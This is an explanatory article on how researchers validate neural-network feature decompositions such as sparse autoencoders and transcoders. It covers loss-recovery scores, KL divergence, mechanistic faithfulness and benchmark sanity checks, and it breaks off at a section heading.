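# Validation methods for neural network feature decompositions: loss preservation, faithfulness and mechanism

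## What is a feature decomposition, and what could make one correct?

A feature decomposition describes the inside of a neural network as a combination of many simple parts, only a few of which are in use on any one input. Such descriptions come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. The field exists because nobody designs a network's inner workings. Training adjusts millions or billions of unlabeled numbers until the network does its task well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. A clear test requires a clear idea of what would make the hypothesis correct, and researchers have used several such ideas.

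### Activations, layers and loss

Most of this research is on transformer language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, produces a probability for every token that might come next. In between, it computes with vectors (lists of numbers), whose values on a particular input are called the network's activations. The network's weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input.

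Each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions to it:

x′ = x + attention(x and the positions before it)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention brings in information from earlier positions, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. One matrix of weights turns the incoming vector into a row of numbers, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, and a second matrix turns the result back into a vector of the original size. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. The nonlinear function is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

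Training lowers the cross-entropy loss. If the network gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss at that position is −ln p. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 2.30 when p is 0.1. Researchers average this over a large body of text. The loss at a position depends only on p, not on how the network spread the remaining probability over the other tokens.

### Why neurons make poor parts

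Neurons can be poor units to study because a single neuron may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examined a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons and found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Larger units have similar problems. Attention heads, the separate units inside an attention layer, also respond to unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that some representations spread over several layers.

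The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a passage being in French. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present. A space of n dimensions can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions. The directions of any further features must overlap with others, so measuring one feature also picks up a little of those it overlaps with.

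Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when features were usually present, but stored more than two, in non-orthogonal directions, when each feature was rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why rarity matters. A single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two yes-or-no features. ReLU(h) recovers the first and ReLU(−h) the second, unless both features occur together, in which case h is zero and both are missed. If each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs, they occur together on one input in ten thousand.

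A neuron can become polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with one neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires for only one context, the loss is zero there and ln 3 in the other three, which averages 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is lower, at ln 2 or 0.69, because the network can always narrow the next token to two options.

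### Four kinds of decomposition

If a network has more features than dimensions, a decomposition needs more parts than dimensions too. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum over a large learned dictionary of directions:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The directions d and the constant b are the same for every input, and only the strengths z vary. Bricken and colleagues compute the strengths as zⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · (x − b) + cⱼ), where eⱼ is the direction that unit j reads and cⱼ is a constant that sets its threshold. Training reduces the reconstruction error, which is the difference between x and the sum on the right, and penalises the total of the strengths, so that most of them fall to zero. L0 is the average number of strengths above zero at one token position. In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 4,096 units described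 the 512 neurons.

Many papers call these units features. Sharkey and colleagues call them "latents" instead. The separate word is useful because it reserves "feature" for whatever the network itself represents, so the claim that latents match features could still turn out to be false.

A transcoder has nearly the same form and a different target. It reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output:

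MLP(x) ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ, with zⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · x + cⱼ)

Dunefsky and colleagues wanted to trace how one latent affects a later one. With SAEs, this effect passes through all the neurons of the MLP in between, and its strength varies with the input. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct contribution of latent j to a later latent k at the same position is zⱼ × (dⱼ · eₖ). The dot product dⱼ · eₖ depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every input.

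The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, lets a latent read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer ℓ is then a sum of contributions from every layer up to it:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) z(1) + D(2→ℓ) z(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) z(ℓ)

Here z(1) holds the strengths of the latents that read at layer 1, and the columns of D(1→ℓ) are the directions those latents write at layer ℓ. One latent can then represent a feature that persists through ten layers, whereas separate transcoders might need ten latents. Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLPs in the original network with the CLT, keep the attention layers, and call the result a replacement model.

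Weight decompositions split the parameters themselves. A matrix of weights W becomes a sum of matrices of the simplest possible kind, those of rank one:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Each part measures how much of the direction v its input contains and outputs that much of the direction u. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) used an early method of this family, with larger parts that could span several layers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a complete small language model into rank-one parts, with training that favours using few parts on any one input. They object that transcoders have a different functional form from the network, which makes it hard to relate a transcoder's description of the computation to the network's weights and nonlinearities.

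### From what a layer holds to what it does

An SAE describes the contents of a layer. Sharkey and colleagues point out that it finds the directions the network's mechanisms act on but does not describe the mechanisms themselves. This gap is tolerable if the aim is only to describe the layer's contents. If the latents make sense and add up to the activation vector, the SAE validly describes that vector, even if the network's later steps look messy when expressed in terms of those latents.

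Explaining a layer with a transcoder involves a bolder claim, because the transcoder has its own way of computing the layer's output from its input. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, describes the move from SAEs to transcoders as a switch from modelling representation to modelling computation, and admits underrating how radical a change it was. Even if all of a transcoder's latents are easy to understand and its predictions are accurate on ordinary text, it may compute the output differently from the network.

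### Three standards of correctness

The weakest standard in common use is loss preservation. A decomposition preserves the loss if the network's average loss on a body of text stays the same when the decomposition replaces the part of the network it describes.

Output preservation requires the replacement's outputs to match the original network's on each input separately. Two networks can have the same average loss without meeting this standard. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, "yes" and "no", and there are two texts, one followed by "yes" and the other by "no". The original network gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 after both texts, and its replacement gives "no" a probability of 0.8 after both. Each network gives the right word a probability of 0.8 on one text and 0.2 on the other, so each has an average loss of (0.22 + 1.61)/2, or about 0.92, even though they favour opposite words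 on both texts.

The usual measure of such disagreement is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same tokens:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over tokens of P(token) × ln [P(token) / Q(token)]

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. In the example it is 0.8 ln 4 − 0.2 ln 4, about 0.83, on both texts. With three or more words, two networks can have the same loss on every input and still produce different outputs. For example, if both give the right word probability 0.5, one may give the other two words 0.4 and 0.1 while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.4. Some methods train for output preservation directly. Shi and colleagues describe end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to minimise the KL divergence between the outputs of the original network and those of the network with the SAE inserted.

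Mechanistic faithfulness, the most demanding standard, requires the decomposition to reach the output through the same intermediate steps as the network. Olah explains the idea with sorting algorithms. Henglein (2008), in *What is a sorting function*, treats a sorting function purely as a relation between input and output, and in this sense selection sort and insertion sort compute the same function. Selection sort repeatedly swaps the smallest unplaced item into the next slot. Insertion sort takes the items in order and slides each one left to its place among those before it. Both turn the list 4, 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 4, but selection sort passes through 1, 3, 2, 4, while insertion sort passes through 3, 4, 2, 1 and then 2, 3, 4, 1.

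Two programs are extensionally equivalent if they return the same output for every input. Intensional equivalence also requires them to use the same procedure, which these two programs do not. Their results match on every input list but can differ if we interfere partway through a run. Suppose we overwrite the first slot with a 9 after each program's first rearrangement. Selection sort never goes back to that slot and ends with 9, 2, 3, 4, while insertion sort ends with 1, 2, 9, 4.

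Published definitions of mechanistic faithfulness use both ways of telling the programs apart. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it gives at each layer match the network's. Ameisen and colleagues measure how closely the replacement's response to a disturbance matches the original's. These definitions can disagree. A transcoder that gave exactly the right MLP output on every text in a sample would match the network's state after that layer, but it might still respond differently to a disturbance in its input. Shi and colleagues set a similar standard for the top level of their scale of claims about features, which requires correct predictions about interventions not used to fit the account.

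If a decomposition met these standards perfectly, mechanistic faithfulness would imply output preservation, and output preservation would imply loss preservation. Real decompositions meet the standards only approximately, so these implications may not hold. For example, a decomposition that correctly describes half of a network's steps but omits the rest will have a poor loss, even though the steps it includes are correct.

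Olah worries that two mechanisms that agree on ordinary text may generalise differently on inputs outside the sample, which is a practical reason to use the strongest standard. Bushnaq and colleagues add that anyone who wants to change a network's behaviour by editing its weights needs to know what those weights do.

"Faithfulness" on its own can refer to any of the three standards. Dunefsky and colleagues measure a transcoder's faithfulness as a difference in average loss. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a faithful interpretation as one whose outputs stay within a set error of the original's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate behavioural faithfulness, which concerns outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which concerns the steps. Bushnaq and colleagues use "parameter-faithful" to mean only that the components add up to the network's weights.

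### Ablation, and the problem of proxies

The most common way to interfere with a network is ablation, which removes the contribution of one part by replacing its normal value. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual replacements: zero, the part's average over many inputs, or its value on a different input (resampling ablation). If a latent has a value of 5 on the current text, 0.3 on average and 2 on another text, the three methods would insert 0, 0.3 and 2. The researcher then compares the network's output before and after the ablation. The choice of replacement matters because zero is the usual value of a sparse latent but may be a value that a neuron almost never takes, and setting such a neuron to zero puts the network in a state that does not occur in ordinary use.

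Ablation and similar methods matter because a part of a decomposition can be a proxy. A proxy tracks a real cause in the data, or predicts that cause's effect, without being the cause inside the network. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request. The refusal might depend on an internal concept of toxicity, or on something that tends to accompany toxic text, such as the mention of particular demographic groups. Suppose the mention causes this network's refusals, and nearly all the sampled texts that mention those groups are also toxic. A latent that fires on toxicity will then predict the refusals very well, though toxicity plays no part in producing them.

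Olah built the other kind of proxy, which predicts the effect. The network processed each coordinate of its input separately, and one input recurred often in the data. The transcoder learned a latent that detected this whole input and produced the whole output in one step. The latent helped to produce the right output, but nothing in the network corresponded to it.

We can tell a proxy from the real cause by looking at inputs where the two differ. For example, when a polite text mentions one of the groups, the network refuses but the toxicity latent stays at zero. If only one text in a thousand is like this, the mismatch will barely change an average over the sample.

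## What does a loss-recovery score measure?

A researcher who has trained an SAE or a transcoder usually begins by putting it inside the network and checking how much worse the network then predicts text. The check takes three runs over the same sample. In the first run the network works normally, and its average loss is L_intact. In the second, the researcher computes the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector at one layer, overwrites the original vector with it at every token position, and lets the later layers carry on with their ordinary weights. This gives L_spliced. (A transcoder's prediction overwrites the output of an MLP layer instead.) The third run gives L_ablated, the loss when something uninformative, such as a vector of zeros, takes the activation's place. The score combines the three losses:

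loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_spliced) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

A score of 1, or 100%, means that splicing in the reconstruction did not increase the average loss. A score of 0 means that it increased the average loss as much as the ablation did.

### How the baseline sets the score

Suppose the intact network has a loss of 3.0, and splicing in the SAE raises it to 3.3. If replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss to 12, the score is (12 − 3.3)/(12 − 3.0), or 97%. If the researcher instead uses the average activation as the replacement, and the loss rises only to 5, the same SAE scores (5 − 3.3)/(5 − 3.0), or 85%.

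In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask report scores under both baselines for eight SAEs at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model. The smallest SAE, with 768 latents, recovers 91.5% of the loss relative to zeros and 87.6% relative to the average activation. The largest, with 98,304 latents, recovers 98.0% and 97.0%. For both, the unrecovered share is about 1.5 times as large under the average-activation baseline. At layer 3 of another model, Pythia-410M, the ratio is only about 1.2, so no fixed ratio converts scores from one baseline to the other.

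Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues object to the zero baseline in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Setting the residual stream to zero deletes everything earlier layers have written there, which raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

Some interpretability researchers object to the linear scale too. Early in training, a network's loss drops quickly as the network learns word frequencies and common phrases, but late in training even a small improvement takes a lot of learning. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 therefore undoes far more learning than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, yet the two count equally in the score. Suppose the invented network above needed ten times as much training compute to reach a loss of 3.0 as to reach 3.3. The SAE that scored 97% would then have lost the benefit of 90% of the training compute. By the same formula,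 a separate, weaker language model with a loss of 3.6 on the same text would score 93%, although it shares no parts with the network.

Researchers who still use the score reply that it ranks SAEs correctly. For a given layer, network, text sample and baseline, L_intact and L_ablated are the same for every SAE, so a lower spliced loss always means a higher score. Bussmann and Leask's eight GPT-2 SAEs therefore rank in the same order under both baselines. This is a good reason to use the score to compare training methods. It does not support the claim that an SAE explains 97% of what a layer represents. It also does not justify comparing scores between sites, because ablating the residual stream raises the loss much more than ablating the output of a single attention or MLP layer.

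Rankings also need to take sparsity into account. The network's own neurons reconstruct a layer's activations perfectly, so they would score 100%. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could also achieve perfect reconstruction, using only one latent at a time, by having a latent for every possible activation vector. This SAE would be perfectly sparse but have no interesting structure.

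### Pretraining compute recovered

Gao and colleagues proposed a different measure, the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as the spliced network, as a share of the compute used to train the original. Bushnaq and colleagues call this "pretraining compute recovered" and calculate it from the original network's training curve. If the spliced network has the same loss as the original did 10% of the way through training, the score is 10%.

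That result came from the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained. It had 16 million latents and decomposed GPT-4's residual stream about five-sixths of the way through the network. On the usual scale, with zeros as the baseline, the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss.

The GPT-4 figure dates from 2024, and few others have been published. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still used it to illustrate how much splicing degrades a model. Bushnaq and colleagues' weight decomposition of a small model recovered between 8% and 27%, depending on the ablation method, and they knew of no other published figure to compare theirs with. One obstacle is that the measure requires the original network's training curve, or a family of smaller models trained in the same way, and outside researchers often have neither.

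The measure also depends on how efficiently the developers trained the network. If they trained it long past the point of diminishing returns, the end of the training curve is nearly flat, and a tiny rise in loss corresponds to a large share of the compute. Bushnaq and colleagues give a similar warning about comparing figures from different networks. The spliced network and the partly trained one have the same average loss but may reach it in different ways, so a figure of 10% does not mean that the SAE has captured a tenth of the network's mechanisms.

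*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* adjusts the language model to suit the SAE. This may help someone who wants a working model with interpretable parts. It is a weaker test of the SAE, because any lower loss after the adjustment is measured on the adjusted model, not on the one that the SAE originally described.

### Four things a reconstruction can preserve

Besides loss, an SAE can be scored on the share of variance it explains, which is one minus the ratio of its squared reconstruction error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. This score depends only on the vectors at the SAE's own layer, so a direction in which activations vary widely counts for a lot even if later layers ignore it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found a direction in GPT-2 small that an ordinary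 SAE represented faithfully even though the direction mattered little to the network's output.

Still, variance is often a fair guide to outputs. When Gao and colleagues enlarged their SAEs and held L0 fixed, the squared error and the KL divergence at the output followed a smooth power law. The relationship broke down when they changed the number of active latents after training.

A reconstruction may also preserve information that a linear readout could extract, meaning a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict some property of the text. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, fits one readout to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, and measures how much their predictions differ. He proves that reconstructions with equal error and sparsity can preserve different readouts. For example, the activation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) could be reconstructed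 as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), or as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both reconstructions have a squared error of 0.25 and could use one latent per vector, but the first distorts a readout of the first coordinate and the second distorts a readout of the second coordinate.

Deshpande then trained pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small. The SAEs in each pair differed only in that one had an extra penalty for distorting readouts. In three pairs, the penalty reduced the distortion by 10.6% to 11.4% without increasing reconstruction error.

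A reconstruction can preserve information that the network itself cannot use. If a reconstruction rotated every activation vector in the same way, a researcher could fit new readouts and lose nothing, but the network's later layers, whose weights stay fixed, would receive vectors pointing in the wrong directions. Deshpande therefore keeps the ordinary reconstruction error in the training objective. Unlike readouts, the spliced loss measures how well the frozen network performs with the reconstruction as its input.

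Matching the full output distribution is even more demanding. Some researchers doubt that an SAE should reproduce all of it, because small differences among unlikely tokens may be noise. KL divergence partly addresses this concern by weighting each token by its probability under the original network.

Even KL is usually an average, though, so an SAE can match the network more closely on text in general while matching it less closely on a particular skill. In Deshpande's experiment, the SAEs with the readout penalty had a slightly lower output KL than their partners on ordinary web text, at 0.97 to 0.99 times the size. But they were 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate on indirect object identification, a task in which the network must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to" with the right name.

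### Are an SAE's errors worse than random ones?

If an SAE left out only noise, its errors should do little harm to the network. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) revisits an experiment by Wes Gurnee that seemed to show the opposite. Gurnee replaced an activation vector with either its SAE reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original, and compared the effects. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the reconstruction raised the KL divergence roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer. The gap remained when he replaced the vector at only one token position, so errors building up across the text could not fully explain it. This suggested that SAEs make systematic mistakes in directions that matter to the network.

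Lee and Heimersheim argue that Gurnee's random points were too gentle a comparison. Gurnee chose their directions uniformly, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the network responds more strongly to changes in those directions. Lee and Heimersheim tried two more realistic kinds of error. One was the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the other was the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data. At equal length, both generally raised the KL divergence by about as much as the SAE's errors did. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers.

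The comparison has to be chosen carefully. Earlier experiments moved one activation towards another, which also subtracts part of the original vector, and Lee and Heimersheim found that this subtraction accounted for much of the effect. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that GPT-2 is more sensitive to movement towards activations the model itself generated than to movement in random directions. It also found that real activations are surrounded by a plateau, a region in which small changes barely affect the output, while its synthetic activations, which combined SAE latents, had no plateau. Knowing which latents an activation contains, and some statistics about them, was therefore not enough to imitate it.

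With the correction, SAE errors no longer look unusually harmful for their size, but they are still harmful. If activations are sums of feature directions, the difference between two real activations is a mixture of the network's own features. An SAE's error does about as much damage as such a difference, as we would expect if the error contained features that the network uses.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits an SAE's reconstruction error into the part that a linear function of the original activation can predict and the remainder. In a test on one SAE, new SAEs trained on the remainder had worse reconstruction and less interpretable latents than new SAEs trained on the predictable part. The two parts therefore seem to differ in kind, and adding more latents of the usual sort may not remove both. Braun and colleagues cite evidence from Marks and colleagues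 (2024) that a significant amount of the causal effect on a network's performance can pass through the reconstruction error rather than the latents. An explanation that lists only latents would omit that part of the computation, even if the latents are easy to interpret.

### What the 2026 certificate bounds

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a mathematical certificate of SAE faithfulness. Its name might suggest a guarantee that the SAE stays within some distance of the network. In fact the certificate is an upper limit on the original network's own expected loss on new text from the same source:

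loss of original ≤ loss of spliced network + average gap + D × miss rate

The spliced network here may use only the latents that were active in a separate calibration sample, and the miss rate is how often new text activates a latent outside that set. The average gap is the absolute difference between the original and spliced networks' losses on each text, averaged over texts. D is the largest possible difference between two losses. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal keep D finite by averaging the network's probabilities equally with a uniform distribution, which makes D about 17 bits for Meta's Llama-3-8B. A further margin covers sampling error and shrinks as the test sample grows.

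Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that running the network and measuring its loss directly gives a tighter upper bound than going through an SAE. They use the SAE to see whether the bound is still informative after the SAE's errors have loosened it. They call the bound "non-vacuous" if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B.

This is a low bar. At layer 20, the spliced network's loss is 8.73 bits, the average gap is 3.45 and the miss rate adds 0.34, so the limit comes to 12.52 bits before the sampling margin. The original's measured loss is only 5.29. The certificate is non-vacuous, yet the spliced network and the original have the same favourite next token at only 36% of positions. The results for several layers show how the limit and the agreement vary together:

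| Layer with the SAE | Loss when spliced (bits) | Same favourite token | Limit before sampling margin (bits) | Can it fall below 16.97? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 1% | 26.29 | No |
| 12 | 12.13 | 15% | 19.32 | No |
| 16 | 10.72 | 18% | 17.05 | No |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36% | 12.52 | Yes |
| 24 | 7.90 | 47% | 10.72 | Yes |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67% | 7.17 | Yes |

The average gap improves on a plain comparison of average losses because it takes the difference on each text before averaging. It still does not detect changes in the output that leave the probability of the correct token unchanged. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore use "faithfulness" only for predictive behaviour at the level of loss, and exclude claims about the meaning or causal role of individual latents.

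They also investigated why the early layers do so badly by feeding the reconstruction into the network and comparing the activations with the original ones after each subsequent layer. Errors introduced at layers 4 and 8 grew sharply within a layer or two. Errors introduced at layers 24 to 30 were smaller to begin with and hardly grew. GPT-2 small showed much less difference between layers. A spliced loss therefore depends both on how accurate the reconstruction is and on how strongly the rest of the network amplifies its errors.

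### Training on the output

If ordinary SAEs use latents for directions that don't affect the network's output, one remedy is to train SAEs to preserve that output rather than to reconstruct activations. Braun and colleagues did this with their end-to-end SAEs. They froze the network's weights and kept the usual penalty on how strongly the latents activate. In GPT-2 small, the end-to-end SAEs raised the loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs with the same L0.

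Braun and colleagues then compared SAEs that raised the loss by about the same amount. At layer 6, an ordinary SAE used an average of 69.4 latents per token and raised the loss by 0.145, while an end-to-end SAE used only 27.5 and raised it by 0.144. The end-to-end SAE was clearly better by loss and sparsity, but at every later layer its activations differed from the intact network's much more than the ordinary SAE's did. The network seemed to be reaching nearly the same output through different computations. Braun and colleagues suggest that the SAE might learn a direction that exploits some operation in a later layer which the intact network doesn't use or uses for another purpose.

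To discourage such detours, they trained a third type of SAE with an added penalty for changing the activations at later layers. It used 36.8 latents per token and raised the loss by 0.125, and its errors in the later layers were very similar to those of the ordinary SAE. It therefore kept most of the gain in sparsity despite the added penalty. Deshpande notes later work by Adam Karvonen that recovers much of the benefit with less compute, by training briefly on KL and reconstruction error at the end.

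Braun and colleagues anticipate the objection that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They reply that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This is a persuasive reason for choosing a training objective, but it does not make the resulting score independent evidence about the mechanism, because training rewards any computation that produces the right output, including one that the original network does not perform.

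Later results give some reason for caution. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations in the directions of SAE latents and found that, at similar L0, latents from SAEs trained on the output alone influenced the output least of the three types. They had expected end-to-end latents to have a stronger influence, although comparing the types at equal L0 may not be fair. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on several objectives and found that each overfitted to its own training objective.

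Of the three standards of correctness, a loss-recovery score directly measures only loss preservation, and it does so best when the researcher also publishes the raw losses. A poor score also rules out output preservation, since the average loss cannot change unless some outputs do, but a good score does not settle whether outputs are preserved. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness.

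The limitation is most serious for transcoders. When a researcher splices in an SAE, every layer of the original network still runs, so later activations can at least reveal whether the computation took a different route through the network. A transcoder replaces the MLP layer whose computation it is supposed to explain. If its output matches that layer's output, all later activations match too, so they can't reveal how the transcoder computed it.

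## Do high benchmark scores show that the true features were found?

A loss score measures the quality of a whole dictionary, so researchers also test individual latents. SAEBench is the standard collection of such tests, and three of them come up repeatedly in the debate over SAEs.

In automated interpretability, one language model describes the texts that activate a latent, and another uses only that description to predict which other texts will activate it. Sparse probing picks the few latents that best track a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect the concept from those latents alone. RAVEL tests causal editing, for example by replacing some of the latent values at the word "Paris" with those from "Tokyo" and checking whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

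High scores on these tests are good evidence that an SAE found the network's features only if an SAE that missed them would score badly. One way to check this is to create data whose features are known. Another is to build an SAE that should fail because a large part of it is random, and see whether it scores badly.

### Data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. They made each activation vector by adding together about 20 randomly chosen directions, each with a random strength. They then trained four popular types of SAE on these vectors, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the number of features and sparsity of the data.

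The four types differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest latents at each position. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch of positions, so the number can vary between positions. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs train a series of dictionaries, each contained in the next.

Korznikov and colleagues checked whether an SAE had found a feature by looking for the latent whose direction had the highest cosine similarity with the feature's. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity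 above 0.8.

Real features vary enormously in frequency, so a second dataset used features that were active in anywhere from about one vector in 16 to about one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. An SAE can explain this much variance while missing most features because the frequent features are active so much more often. By a rough calculation, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations.

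TopK's success with equally common features shows that the data contained enough information to recover them, so the other SAEs failed because of their design or training. It is less clear how far this result generalises. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic dataset with correlated and hierarchical features. TopK again scored higher, with an average cosine similarity of 0.825 against 0.489 for BatchTopK when both used 100 latents at a time. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained several types of SAE, including BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, on the same dataset with its recommended settings, and they scored between 0.56 and 0.79 on a similar measure. The two measures are not identical, but the gap suggests that some of the failures may depend on the training settings.

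### When training favours the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues made their features independent of one another, but real concepts often form hierarchies. For example, every occurrence of "short" is also a word that starts with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows that when features form a hierarchy, the sparsity penalty can reward an SAE for describing them wrongly.

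Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. An accurate SAE would represent the word with two latents, each at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. But the SAE could instead learn a single latent in the direction of s + w and turn off the "starts with S" latent for this word. The reconstruction would still be perfect, with a total strength of only √2, or about 1.41. Training penalises total strength, so it favours the second solution. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the latent for "short" has absorbed the more general feature.

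Chanin and colleagues found this case in a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S but did not fire on "short". A latent for "short" fired instead, and ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Ablating it had little effect once they had removed the "starts with S" component from its direction. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not eliminate it.

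Someone who relied on the first latent to detect words starting with S would miss some of them without knowing it. The problem would barely affect an auto-interpretation score if few of the test texts contained an absorbed word.

Absorption often accompanies feature splitting, where a concept has one latent in a small SAE but several in a larger one. For instance, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a lower-case l. Splitting does less harm than absorption, because each latent still does what it appears to do. But if the network has only one set of features, splitting makes it unclear which dictionary is the right one.

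### SAEs with random parts

In a real network nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues measured how well an SAE could score when they prevented it from learning them properly. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents for 2,304 dimensions, and restricted either the decoder (the directions that the latents write) or the encoder (the directions that they read). They used three baselines:

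- In the frozen decoder, the write directions keep their random starting values.
- In the frozen encoder, the read directions keep their random starting values, and only the thresholds and the write directions can change.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the write directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

The scores below are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, about halfway through the network. Guessing would score 0.5 on probing.

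| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On auto-interpretation, where guessing would score 0.5, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Frozen versions of the TopK SAEs that had done well on synthetic data also remained competitive.

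Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match fully trained SAEs holds only if we take the best baseline for each test. The frozen decoder came closest on probing but did poorly on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did well on causal editing and worse on probing. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons, covering two types of SAE, three layers from two models and five frozen variants. The fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30, and did significantly better on one-latent probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20.

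The causal-editing scores also need some care, because an edit that did nothing should score about 0.5. The score averages two parts, one for changing the intended attribute and one for leaving other attributes alone, and such an edit would fail the first and pass the second. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing. The fully trained SAE of the same type scored only 0.527, so the scores barely differed between a useless SAE and a trained one at that layer. The soft-frozen decoder's 0.73 in Gemma is more impressive.

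### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

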